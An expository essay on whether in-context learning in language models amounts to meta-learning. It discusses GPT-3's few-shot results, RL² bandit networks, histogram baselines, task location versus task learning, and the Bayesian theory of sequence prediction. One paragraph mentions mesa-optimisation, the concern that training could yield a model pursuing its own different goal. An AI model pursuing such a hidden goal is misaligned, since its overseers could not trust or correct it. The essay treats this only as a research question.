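# Meta-learning in language models: does in-context learning amount to learning how to learn?

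## Background: learning in the weights, learning in the context, and learning to learn

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. In-context learning is the improvement such a model shows on a task, without retraining, when the text it receives contains examples of that task. The term became common after Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3, a language model built at OpenAI. They described the effect as a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, which machine-learning researchers had by then pursued for three decades. Researchers still dispute whether that description fits. Some think the examples mostly help the model recognise a task it has already learned. Others point out that even a histogram becomes more accurate with more data, so improvement alone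 does not show that a model has learned to learn.

### What training changes and what a prompt changes

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words or parts of words. In GPT-3, a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average. The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many stored numbers, called weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

Training sets the weights in small steps. A program feeds the network a passage of text, and at each position the network produces probabilities for the next token. The program compares these with the token that actually came next, works out which small change to each weight would have made that token more probable, and makes the change. Brown and colleagues ran this procedure over 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. The procedure includes nothing specific to translation or arithmetic. If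 the finished model can translate, it learned to do so because translating helps predict text that contains translations.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A prompt changes the model's activations, the temporary values that the network computes from the text it receives. Activations from earlier tokens feed the computation at later ones, so a line at the top of a prompt can alter the prediction at the bottom. The text that the model can use in this way is its context, which in GPT-3 holds at most 2,048 tokens. Clearing the context also clears the activations, so the next user gets the same weights with no trace of the previous user's examples.

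A language model can learn in two ways. In-weights learning changes the weights, either in the initial training (pretraining) or in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a dataset for one task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and works entirely through the activations.

A concrete prompt helps here. One of the tasks that Brown and colleagues invented for GPT-3 takes a word, inserts a random punctuation mark or space between its letters, and asks for the original word back:

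```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
p/l.a!n e.t = planet
g!a.r/d e!n =
```

The first line is their own example, and the other two follow its pattern. The model predicts the next token, just as it did in training. If the solved lines have had the intended effect, the model assigns "garden" a high probability.

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples. Brown and colleagues usually supplied between 10 and 100, as many as the context would hold. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction in ordinary language. Many-shot is a later term for prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, which need a far longer context than GPT-3 had. These labels count the examples in the prompt, not how often the task appeared in training. A model given a zero-shot translation request may well have been trained on a great many translations.

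### Learning to learn before language models

Meta-learning is training on many tasks that produces a better way of learning new ones. Harlow reported in 1949 that animals learned progressively faster over a series of tasks with the same abstract structure. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) connects this finding with the artificial systems described below. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis was inspired by evolution, which shapes a learning procedure that is encoded in the genes and carried out by each individual's brain. He proposed programs that would evolve better methods of evolving, with further levels stacked on top.

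Meta-learning had a working definition by the time of Thrun and Pratt's 1998 book on the subject. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) restates that definition, saying that meta-learning occurs when an agent improves on each new task more rapidly, on average, than it did on past ones. The definition concerns the speed of improvement within a task, so a system that performs well from its first attempt has not necessarily become a better learner.

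Meta-learning is usually described as two loops. A slow outer loop runs across tasks and sets the weights, while a fast inner loop adapts to a single task. In some systems the inner loop also adjusts weights, but in the line of work that leads to language models, the weights stay fixed during the inner loop. People tend to find it odd at first that a network can learn without changing its weights.

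In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Every training episode used a different mathematical function from one family, such as the quadratics. At each step the network received an input *x* and the correct *y* for the previous step, and had to produce the *y* for the current *x*. According to Wang and colleagues, after enough episodes the network could improve on a new function even with its weights held constant. The hidden state accumulated information about the current function, and the weights determined how to use that information.

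In 2016, Santoro and colleagues applied the same arrangement to images, using a network with an added memory. They tested it on Omniglot, which has only 20 drawings of each of its 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) describes a version of the test that uses characters absent from training and gives the network one drawing at a time, together with the correct label of the previous drawing. The weights therefore cannot contain the answers, and the network has to remember each label when it first appears and apply it to later drawings of the same character. According to *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017), the Santoro model did this successfully after a single presentation.

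The simplest experiment of Wang and colleagues is the clearest case here because the right answer is known. The task is a two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers. Each lever gives a reward of either 1 or 0, with a probability that is drawn at random for each episode and stays fixed within it. The network gets 100 pulls per episode. Before each pull, it receives the number of the pull, the lever it last chose and the reward that followed. Its hidden state resets at the start of each episode, so only its weights can carry anything over from the previous machine.

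The outer loop was an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts weights to increase reward, and it ran for 20,000 episodes. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights, gave the network 300 new machines, and measured regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse lever. The frozen network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms for such problems. It had higher regret than the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal here, meaning that no method has a lower expected loss when the machines come from this known source. When the experimenters removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance, so the gain depended on what happened within the episode. The published curves average the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so they are weaker evidence of how the method usually performs than of how well it can perform.

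In this experiment, the outer loop produced a learning rule, a procedure that turns the experience so far into the next choice. Nobody wrote that rule, and it need not resemble the algorithm that trained the weights. It is also fitted to its task family, the distribution of tasks from which the training episodes came. Wang and colleagues showed this with a second set of machines whose two payout probabilities always sum to one, so pulling either lever gives information about both. A rule trained on such machines can use that information, but the standard algorithms cannot. Wang and colleagues claim only that the learned rules generalise "to a certain extent" to related families.

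Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, arrived at nearly the same design in the same month. They describe the weights as encoding a fast learning algorithm and the activations as storing that algorithm's state on the current task. With 50 levers and only 10 pulls, their network collected an average reward of 6.8, against 6.5 for the Gittins index and 5.1 for random choice. With 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, at 438.9 against 463.7. When they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins method, it matched that method's performance, so the network could evidently represent the better rule, but the outer loop had failed to find it. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) similarly concludes that this family of methods performs close to the optimal algorithms on simple problems, and leaves harder ones to future work.

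### GPT-3 and the two loops

Brown and colleagues applied this picture to language models. Pretraining on text is the outer loop. The inner loop, which they called "in-context learning", is whatever happens inside the network as it processes one sequence. They considered the method closest in structure to RL², and also similar to Hochreiter's, because in all three the activations adapt while the weights stay fixed.

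A footnote in the paper limits the claim a good deal. The terms are meant "to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training. "Meta-learning" covers both because it refers to an arrangement of loops. A model that only recognised familiar tasks would still qualify, although it would not meet the older definition, which requires that the system has become better at learning.

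Their main exhibit was a set of curves for the symbol-removal task shown above, with accuracy plotted against the number of examples in the prompt for three sizes of model. The full results give these points on the curves:

| Model size (weights) | Accuracy with 1 example | Accuracy with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| 13 billion | 6.6% | 27.3% |
| 175 billion | 45.4% | 67.2% |

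With no examples, the largest model's accuracy was 8.3%. The first example raised it by about 37 percentage points, and the next 99 together added about 22. The smallest of the three models barely improved. Adding a plain-language instruction to the examples also raised accuracy. Brown and colleagues called the curves of accuracy against number of examples "in-context learning curves" and stressed that no weights changed as examples were added.

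They found the same general trends with model size and number of examples on most of the tasks they studied, though the gains varied a lot. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.4% with no examples to 25.3% with one and 41.5% with 64. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with a few-shot prompt. They guessed that the model needs several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank format. On some tasks, examples hardly helped. When asked to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, which is no better than chance. When asked to restore words spelled backwards, it got fewer than one in 200 right, even with 100 examples.

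The analogy between GPT-3 and the earlier systems is imperfect because those systems trained on explicit sets of tasks. Duan and colleagues assumed a known set of problems and a distribution to sample them from. The image classifiers that *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) reviews trained directly on many randomly generated one-shot problems. In each case, the training procedure was designed to reward good use of the examples within an episode. GPT-3, however, trained on ordinary text. As a Stanford AI Lab blog post puts it, "the mystery is that the LM isn't trained to learn from examples."

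Brown and colleagues suggested how the gap might close. Text sometimes repeats a small task within a single passage, as a page of sums or a bilingual word list does, and a model can predict the later items more easily if it uses the earlier ones. Pretraining on enough text might then amount to training on a broad family of tasks that nobody had to write down. This is plausible but harder to test. In the bandit experiments, the researchers knew that each test machine was a fresh draw and could compute the best score any method could reach, but neither was possible with GPT-3.

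"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" offers some evidence on whether GPT-3 learns tasks from the prompt or has already learned them in training. A search of the training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the test found only 17, so the model can hardly have memorised most of the answers, though the search doesn't show how much practice at addition it had. The paper argues that the symbol task is so artificial that it is unlikely to occur in web text, and that the model does appear to learn it at test time, but concedes that this could not be confirmed with certainty. It also describes a spectrum from test examples just like those in training, through familiar tasks in an unfamiliar format, to entirely new skills. It expects GPT-3's position on this spectrum to vary by task, and says that translation must be learned in pretraining.

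Some of the disagreement since then is about the word "learning". In an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, the researcher Sewon Min said that if learning means gaining an intrinsic ability the model did not have before, it has to involve updates to the weights. By that definition, in-context learning is not learning, and no experiment could show otherwise. Evidence can only help answer a question that leaves open whether learning requires weight updates. When a language model with fixed weights improves as its context fills with examples, has training given it a learning rule that can acquire a new input-output relation, or do the examples pick out a task that its weights already contain?

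## What in-context learning would need beyond what a histogram does

A histogram makes better predictions as it receives more data, without any prior training, so it is a useful baseline for a language model. If a histogram can do something, a language model's ability to do the same is no evidence that training has produced a way of learning.

To build one, divide the possible outcomes into bins and count how many of the draws so far have landed in each. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density estimation with LLMs*, give a standard formula for turning the counts into a forecast. If there have been *n* draws and *n_i* of them fell in bin *i*, the predicted probability that the next draw falls in bin *i* is

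```
(n_i + a) / (n + a × M)
```

where *M* is the number of bins and *a* is the pseudo-count, the number of imaginary observations that each bin holds before any data arrive. The imaginary observations spread the first forecast evenly over the bins, and real ones gradually outweigh them. Liu and colleagues use 100 bins and a pseudo-count of 1, so after 200 real draws the imaginary observations still make up a third of the total. A smaller pseudo-count lets the forecast move faster, at the price of more erratic forecasts when there is little data.

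If the draws come independently from a source that doesn't change, the histogram's forecasts approach the true probabilities, whatever they are. Its error falls as the draws accumulate, much as GPT-3's error fell on many tasks when Brown and colleagues put more examples in the prompt. Yet the histogram has no trained weights, and no earlier task has influenced it. We would therefore expect performance to improve with more in-context examples both in a model that has learned to learn and in one that only counts.

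### A rule fitted to one family of coins

Suppose a bag holds many coins that look identical. Half land heads 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. Someone takes out a coin, flips it repeatedly, and wants a forecast before each flip.

The best forecasts for this bag come from Bayes' rule. Before the first flip, the two kinds of coin are equally likely, so the forecast for heads is 0.5. A head is nine times as likely from a mostly-heads coin as from a mostly-tails coin, so one head makes the odds 9 to 1 that the coin is mostly-heads, a probability of 0.9. The forecast for another head is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second head raises the odds to 81 to 1 and the forecast to 0.89. A two-bin histogram with a pseudo-count of 1 gives forecasts of 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two.

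| Flips seen | Forecast of heads if all were heads: fitted rule | Forecast of heads if all were heads: histogram | Average loss: fitted rule | Average loss: histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened next, so a forecaster who always says 50% loses 1 bit per flip. The loss columns average this over all the coins in the bag and all the ways the flips can fall. Both methods improve with data and approach 0.47 bits, the lowest average loss possible with these coins. But the histogram needs two flips to beat the fitted rule's loss after one, and four flips to beat its loss after two.

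The source of the fitted rule doesn't matter. A programmer given a description of the bag could derive it in a few lines. A network could also learn it by training on many coins from the bag, as Wang and colleagues' network learned its strategy for slot machines. In that case the outer loop would have produced a faster learner.

The fitted rule does badly if we put a fair coin in the bag. Its forecast depends only on the lead, the number of heads minus the number of tails, and with a fair coin the lead wanders up and down without settling. The forecast is 0.5 when the lead is zero, 0.82 when heads are one ahead, and at least 0.89 when they are two or more ahead. After 100 flips there is only an 8% chance of an exact tie, so the forecast is nearly always close to 0.9 or 0.1. The rule's average loss on a fair coin rises from 1.38 bits after one flip to about 1.67 bits after 100, although ignoring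 the flips and always forecasting 0.5 would give a loss of only 1 bit. The histogram's forecast converges to 0.5, and after 100 flips its loss is within about 0.01 of the minimum. With a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the fitted rule's forecast ends up at 0.9 and stays there, while the histogram's converges to 0.7.

A learned rule can therefore work faster within its task family but become less general. How much generality it loses depends on how it represents the family. A histogram with a pseudo-count of about 0.28 instead of 1 gives 0.82 after one head and 0.89 after two, just as the fitted rule does, and it still converges to 0.5 on a fair coin. A program that found the value 0.28 by practising on many coins would have learned to learn in a very modest way, even though the result would still be a histogram, because training would have made its rule better suited to its tasks.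 The histogram with a pseudo-count of 1 also makes an assumption, since it is the best possible rule for a different family, in which every degree of bias is equally likely.

### Four questions for the evidence

The coins suggest four separate questions about any system that improves as it sees examples:

1. Do its predictions improve with examples?
2. Did training over many tasks give it a rule that needs fewer examples than a fixed rule?
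3. Does the rule work outside the training family?
4. Does experience with earlier tasks improve the learning of later ones?

The histogram with a fixed pseudo-count improves with examples and works on any coin. But no training made it faster, and it handles its thousandth coin exactly as it did its first. The fitted rule needs fewer flips than the histogram for coins from the bag, but it fails on other coins.

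A program that improves across tasks could start with no information about the bag. It forecasts its first few coins as a histogram would, but it also records how each one turned out, and every coin comes out near 90% or near 10% heads. By its fiftieth coin, the program can forecast a 0.82 chance of heads on the next flip after seeing a single head. Experience with other coins has made it learn faster, as the definition in Thrun and Pratt's book requires. A language model could improve like this during pretraining, as its weights change, or within one long prompt that contains several tasks in a row, with its weights fixed.

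Each question needs different evidence. The curves that Brown and colleagues published for GPT-3 are enough to show that it improves with examples on most of the tasks they tried. A claim about speed requires a comparison with a named competitor that works from the same data. A claim about range requires knowing what the training family contained, which is easy for coins and very hard for a large part of the web. A rule that works on tasks far outside its training family is a general-purpose learner, and much of the excitement and worry about in-context learning is about whether language models contain one.

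### Did a learning algorithm emerge, or just a good policy?

Two arguments about these questions took place in 2020, one about bandit-playing networks and the other about GPT-3. The first began with a claim by Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind and one of Wang's co-authors. He said in an interview that his group had trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, and that a second learning algorithm had emerged inside the network without anyone designing it. On his account, this requires only a system with memory, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains its weights, and a sequence of similar tasks. Readers on an online forum for AI alignment research were particularly struck that the networks kept improving after the researchers had frozen the weights.

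Improving with frozen weights proves little by itself, since a histogram also improves as it gets more data, and it has no weights at all. The frozen network's lead over Thompson sampling and UCB, two good fixed rules, is better evidence, because it shows that training had produced a rule better suited to machines from the training family. The lead is only weak evidence of how well that rule would work on other kinds of machines.

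A machine-learning researcher on the forum objected that these results follow from basic theory and should not have surprised readers. A bandit's payout probabilities are hidden, and when part of the situation is hidden, the best action depends on what has happened so far. A training algorithm that works at all will find something close to the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions. In a bandit task, that policy tries both levers and then favours the better one. On the researcher's view, a network that uses past rewards to choose a lever is no more mysterious than one that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is. The researcher was still willing to call the result a learning algorithm.

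The objection gives a good reason not to be surprised, but it does not show that the network fails to learn. When the payouts are unknown, a good policy is a learning rule, because it uses the record of past pulls and rewards to choose the next pull. It is still a learning rule even if we could predict that training would produce it. Theory also does not guarantee that training will find the best rule, and in the longer bandit tasks of Duan and colleagues it did not.

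Another doubt was that a crude habit might be enough, such as usually picking whichever option had earned the most reward over the last ten tries. Its choices would depend on history and improve within an episode, so it would pass the test of improvement with examples. The network's scores don't exclude every simple rule, but a simple rule would have to match them.

People reacted strongly partly because of a worry that AI safety researchers call mesa-optimisation, which is that training, itself an optimisation process, might produce a model that runs its own optimisation process, perhaps for a different goal. Task scores can't establish that this has happened, because a policy that tallies rewards and one that searches through possible plans may choose the same arms of a bandit. Some readers still took the bandit result as evidence that it happens easily.

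### From a weather forecast to a general-purpose learner

Another forum contributor used a weather example to show that ordinary prediction gradually turns into something that looks like learning. In the simplest case, rainy days always come in pairs, and a trained model predicts a second rainy day after the first, which nobody would call learning from the context.

Next, suppose the weather only tends to persist, with each day repeating the previous day's weather four times out of five. One rainy day then raises the forecast of rain from 0.5 to 0.8. This is almost the jump that the fitted coin rule makes after one head, and someone could describe it as one-shot learning of the "rainy-day task". But unlike the coin rule's forecast, this one stays the same after a second rainy day, because only yesterday's weather matters.

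In a further version, a rainy spell also becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts. The forecast chance of rain now rises with each rainy day in the spell, and its graph looks like a learning curve. In the final version, the patterns themselves change over time. Sometimes sun and rain alternate, sometimes spells become more likely to end the longer they last, and sometimes a cycle of two rainy days and one sunny day repeats. To predict well in this version, a model has to detect the current pattern from recent days. At some point, it may be easier for training to produce a general way of finding patterns than a separate response to each one.

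The contributor concluded that a very good conditional model differs meaningfully from a general-purpose learner. A conditional model gives the right probabilities for what comes next, given what came before, for the kinds of sequence it was trained on. A general-purpose learner can exploit a much wider range of regularities, and the contributor suggested that only this should count as a learner inside the model.

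The distinction is useful, but it can't rest on the form of the computation, because both cases map a history to a forecast. Suppose a law of nature made the chance of rain after *r* rainy days out of *n* exactly (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The histogram would then describe the weather completely, with no hidden quantity left to estimate, but it would make the same forecasts as it does for a coin of unknown bias. Separating the two cases requires testing on sequences unlike those in the training family, where the fitted coin rule fails and a general-purpose learner should do reasonably well.

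This makes the difference one of degree. One participant in the debate compared it to the difference between warm and hot water rather than between water and ice, and pointed out that human reasoning could also be described as a very good conditional model. The contributor who had proposed the distinction agreed that the boundary is fuzzy and gave literary parodies of Harry Potter as a hard case. A model that writes one after a brief demonstration is doing something new, but it relies on a huge amount of prior knowledge, and with the same weights it could not learn the task in an alien language.

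### Locating a task that the model already knows

The weather argument was meant to apply to GPT-3 as well as to the bandit networks. GPT-3 meets Botvinick's requirement of memory even though it has no hidden state like the one a recurrent network carries forward. It can read its whole context whenever it makes a prediction, so it can recompute what a running memory would have held. The disagreement about GPT-3 was over how much it learned from the examples in its context.

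The blogger nostalgebraist raised the doubt in late May 2020, in a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". The post distinguishes knowing how to do a task from "knowing we are doing it right now". On this view, pretraining supplies the skill, and the examples indicate which skill to use. Researchers now call this task location or task recognition. In task learning, by contrast, the examples supply an input-output relation that the model did not already have.

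Arithmetic was the main example. Brown and colleagues put 50 solved sums in the prompt before asking for another, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth sum could convey that the first 49 had not. It might rule out a system in which "52" means 37 and everything else is normal, but a model that has learned ordinary addition from text has no reason to consider such a system. GPT-3 might instead have a general ability to learn formal systems, including fake arithmetics in which the plus sign means something else. Examples would then matter a great deal, because they would determine what the symbols mean. nostalgebraist calls this possibility "wild" and doubts that Brown and colleagues believed in it. The post's other evidence is a graph of GPT-3's scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The scores rise from no examples to one and then stay fairly flat.

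The two-coin rule is a task locator in exactly this sense. It contains two possible tasks, and after two heads it assigns a probability of nearly 99% to one of them, so further flips add little information. If a model stored about a thousand equally likely tasks and each example ruled out half of those remaining, ten examples would be enough to identify the right one. Task location therefore predicts steep early gains and then a plateau, provided that the stored tasks are easy to tell apart. The SuperGLUE graph fits this prediction, though one graph is limited evidence. The symbol-removal task fits less well, because a good part of GPT-3's gain came after the first example. That doesn't refute task location, since some tasks may be hard to tell apart and extra examples may also help the model keep to the right format.

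nostalgebraist also pointed to a result that is harder to explain as location. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it produced a sensible sentence with the word in it. The weights can't have contained the meaning of a word that someone had just made up. They could have contained the general skill of using a newly defined word, so the model may have located that skill and then applied it to new information. nostalgebraist found the result more remarkable than most of the paper's benchmark scores and complained that it rested on six attempts, all successful, when the authors had run proper measurements on some 40 other tasks.

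Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested task location directly. They argued that if examples merely point to a known task, a better description of the task should work as well. They chose French-to-English translation because a few sentence pairs could not teach the vocabulary and grammar. One of their prompts consists of "French:", the sentence, and then "English:". In another, they wrote that a masterful translator was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. The scores below are for two OpenAI models, Babbage and Curie. They are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

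| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 style, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original GPT-3 style, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the simple prompt performed better without examples than the original-style prompt did with ten, and adding ten examples to the simple prompt made almost no difference. A single example made the translations worse. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story and carrying its meaning over into the translation.

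For translation, this is good evidence that examples mostly serve to specify the task. The paper's claim that GPT-3 is often not learning from its examples at all is broader than this evidence supports. Limited money and time kept the detailed comparison to one task, and the skill for that task had to be in the weights already. On Babbage, the simple prompt without examples scored below the original style with ten. Reynolds and McDonell also could not run prompts with 64 examples. Brown and colleagues had reported a score of 38.3 with that many, on a model probably the size of Curie, which was higher than any score in the new experiment. And an experiment in which examples turn out to be unnecessary can't show what they do for a task that is new to the model.

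Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) later formalized task location in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They used PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs to reach a small error with high probability. They assumed that the pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks. Under fairly mild further conditions, they proved that a model with fixed weights can master those tasks efficiently from examples in its context, and they concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. The theorem covers only tasks already in the mixture, so it shows how identification could be enough for those tasks but leaves open what happens with others.

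The concept of location is also unclear, because whether a process is location or learning depends on how finely one divides up what the model already has. If a model stores two coins, choosing between them is clearly location. But if it stores every possible bias from 0 to 1, "locating" the right one is the same as estimating the bias from data, which statisticians count as learning. Brown and colleagues saw part of this problem when they remarked that even for humans, it isn't clear which things they learn from scratch and which they owe to earlier demonstrations.

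### A definition that admits almost any use of context

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) prefer not to draw this distinction. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, they define in-context learning as the ability to use earlier observations in a sequence to improve later predictions, provided that the ability comes from meta-learning over a distribution of sequences. They propose that training on any distribution in which context is useful will produce some form of this ability.

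Their test for usefulness compares two ideal predictors. One is given everything earlier in the sequence, while the other is given only the current observation and its position. Context is useful if the predictor with access to the past has the lower expected loss. Including the position rules out tasks that require the same series of outputs every time. Context is useful for the bag of two kinds of coin, because one earlier flip reduces the best possible loss from 1 bit to 0.68. It would not be useful if every coin in the bag landed heads 90% of the time, because earlier flips would add nothing to what could be learned in training.

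This covers a lot. The simplest case Lampinen and colleagues consider is a memory task, in which a model has to reproduce a list of numbers after a delay. They admit that this hardly seems to count as learning, but a trained model can do it with lists it has never seen. They also include working out from the surrounding text whether "bank" means a financial institution or the side of a river, and choosing a plural verb for "boys" when another noun and verb come in between. Following instructions, playing a role and continuing a series of measurements also count, and few-shot prompting becomes one part of a wide spectrum. So both the weather model and a model that only locates tasks are learning in context.

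The histogram with a fixed pseudo-count doesn't qualify, because it wasn't produced by training over sequences. One whose pseudo-count was learned from many coins would. Lampinen and colleagues say that n-gram models, which predict the next word from the last few words using counts from training text, would also qualify. They expect these models to show basic adaptation to context but no very interesting generalisation.

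One objection to such a broad definition is that it makes the word "learning" meaningless. Lampinen and colleagues reply with cases like the farduddle, in which a model is given a truly new definition and then uses it to answer questions correctly. They hope most readers will agree that the model has learned something, and they think it is a small step to say the same of a model that keeps track of which unfamiliar character a pronoun refers to. The argument is persuasive as a claim about what happens to the information, since in both cases the model takes in something new and uses it later. But it is less persuasive as a guide to capability, because a model can be very good with pronouns and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar skill.

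*Nested Learning* (2025) still uses "in-context learning" broadly, for any ability of a model to adapt to and learn from a given context, whatever the model's architecture or training objective. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) argues that in-context learning does count as learning in the mathematical sense, even though the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples it is given, and that only experiments can fully characterize it.

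Lampinen and colleagues emphasise generalisation, and they make the question about range more precise by dividing it into three. They ask whether a model can learn something really new, whether it can learn the same thing from different kinds of presentation, such as examples, instructions or explanations, and whether it can apply what it has learned flexibly, for instance by extending a function from whole numbers to fractions or by writing code that computes it. They also cite work in which language models, given several related tasks in one prompt, learned the later ones faster than the earlier ones, which bears directly on improvement across tasks.

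A model with this kind of flexibility could learn a coin's bias from a sentence such as "this coin lands heads 70% of the time" as well as from a run of flips, and could then explain why seven heads in the next ten would be unremarkable. A histogram can't use the sentence or give the explanation, because it accepts only draws and returns only a forecast for the next one.

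## What theory predicts when a model is trained to predict sequences

Because training rewards a language model only for giving a high probability to the next token, we can work out what a perfect predictor would do with the examples in its context. On any family of tasks where examples carry information, this predictor improves with more examples, so theory leads us to expect in-context learning. For some families, though, the perfect predictor only needs to count how often each outcome has appeared and predict from those counts.

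### The best forecast for a family of tasks

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the calculation for networks with a memory. A program generates each training sequence by picking a task θ with probability P(θ) and then drawing the symbols x_1 to x_T from that task. The network never receives θ. Before each symbol it produces a forecast q, and its loss is the logarithmic loss used above for the coins. The objective adds up this loss over the positions and averages it over sequences and tasks:

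```
L(q) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) Σ_t −log q(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))
```

Here x stands for a whole sequence. The logarithms at successive positions add up to the logarithm of a product, and this product is the probability q(x) that the forecasts jointly give to the sequence. The inner sum is therefore −log q(x), which doesn't depend on θ. This means we can average over the tasks first, writing P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ) for the overall probability of a sequence:

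```
L(q) = −Σ_x P(x) log q(x)
     = −Σ_x P(x) log P(x) + Σ_x P(x) log [P(x) / q(x)]
```

No choice of q affects the term before the plus sign. The term after it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from forecasting with q when the data follow P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals P. The best forecast at each position is therefore the true probability of the next symbol given the past. Splitting that probability up by task gives

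```
q*(x_t | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) × P(x_t | θ, past)
P(θ | past)    = P(θ) × P(past | θ) / P(past)
```

The predictor takes a weighted average of the forecasts implied by each task. A task's weight is proportional to its frequency in the family times the probability of the data so far under that task. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive.

Counting gives the same forecast as Bayes' rule. Of the training sequences from the bag of coins that begin with a head, nine in ten come from mostly-heads coins, so 82% continue with another head. A network that learns how often heads follows this opening will forecast 0.82. Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as already filtered by Bayes' rule, so a network can reach the right forecasts by fitting frequencies, without calculating a posterior. Once it has done so, its weights contain the mapping from histories to forecasts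 and can stay fixed.

When the tasks form a finite list, not knowing which one applies adds a limited amount to the predictor's loss. The predictor's probability for a sequence is a sum over tasks, and the true task contributes P(θ) × P(x | θ). Over the whole sequence, the predictor's loss can therefore exceed the loss of a predictor that knew the task by at most log 1/P(θ). With the two kinds of coin, this limit is 1 bit in total, however many flips follow. With a thousand equally likely tasks, it is about 10 bits. If the bias can take any value between 0 and 1, no single value has a positive probability, and the total extra loss keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of flips. The distinction between task location and estimation therefore has some mathematical content, since the total extra loss has a fixed limit when choosing from a finite list but not when estimating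 a continuous quantity.

The result assumes that the network can represent the best forecast, that training finds it, and that the test task comes from the training family. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the minimum, and training did not reach it in the longer bandit tasks of Duan and colleagues. For sequences longer than those in training, the forecasts depend on how well the network happens to generalise.

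Ordinary text isn't sorted into tasks, but most of the derivation still holds. For any source of sequences, the best forecast is the true conditional probability, and splitting it up by task is only a way of describing it. Calling a language model Bayesian therefore adds little to the claim that it predicts its training text well, unless someone specifies the tasks. Ortega and colleagues also argue that tasks can arise without anyone designing them. A system with a finite memory that learns from one endless stream of data must return to some memory state again and again. Each return in effect starts a new episode, with the source in a different condition. Training on the stream then amounts to training on many episodes, although it is hard to control what the system learns from them.

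### When the best predictor is a histogram

Suppose now that each task is a fixed distribution over M bins, with probabilities θ_1 to θ_M, and that the draws are independent. We also need to say how common each distribution is in the family. A standard choice, the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, makes the density of a task proportional to

```
θ_1^(a−1) × θ_2^(a−1) × … × θ_M^(a−1)
```

With *a* = 1, all distributions over the bins are equally likely. With a smaller *a*, most sources put the bulk of their probability in a few bins.

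After *n* draws, with *n_i* of them in bin *i*, a task's probability for the data is the product of the factors θ_i^(n_i). Multiplying this by the density above only changes the exponents, from *a* − 1 to *n_i* + *a* − 1. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with *n_i* + *a* in place of *a* for each bin. The best forecast for bin *i* is the average value of θ_i under this new distribution, which is

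```
(n_i + a) / (n + a × M)
```

This is the histogram formula, but the pseudo-count *a* now describes the family. Ortega and colleagues give the case of a coin with *a* = 1, which is the two-bin histogram from the coin example.

A network trained to perfection on this family would give exactly the same forecasts as the histogram. We could not tell from its behaviour on tasks from the family whether it had learned from thousands of sources or a programmer had typed in the formula. No method does better than the histogram on average here, so a network that failed to beat it might still have learned to learn.

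As with the coins, training can affect the pseudo-count *a*, and with many bins this can change the forecasts a lot. With 100 bins and *a* = 1, a single draw raises the forecast for its bin from 1% to about 2%. With *a* = 0.01, it raises the forecast from 1% to 50.5%.

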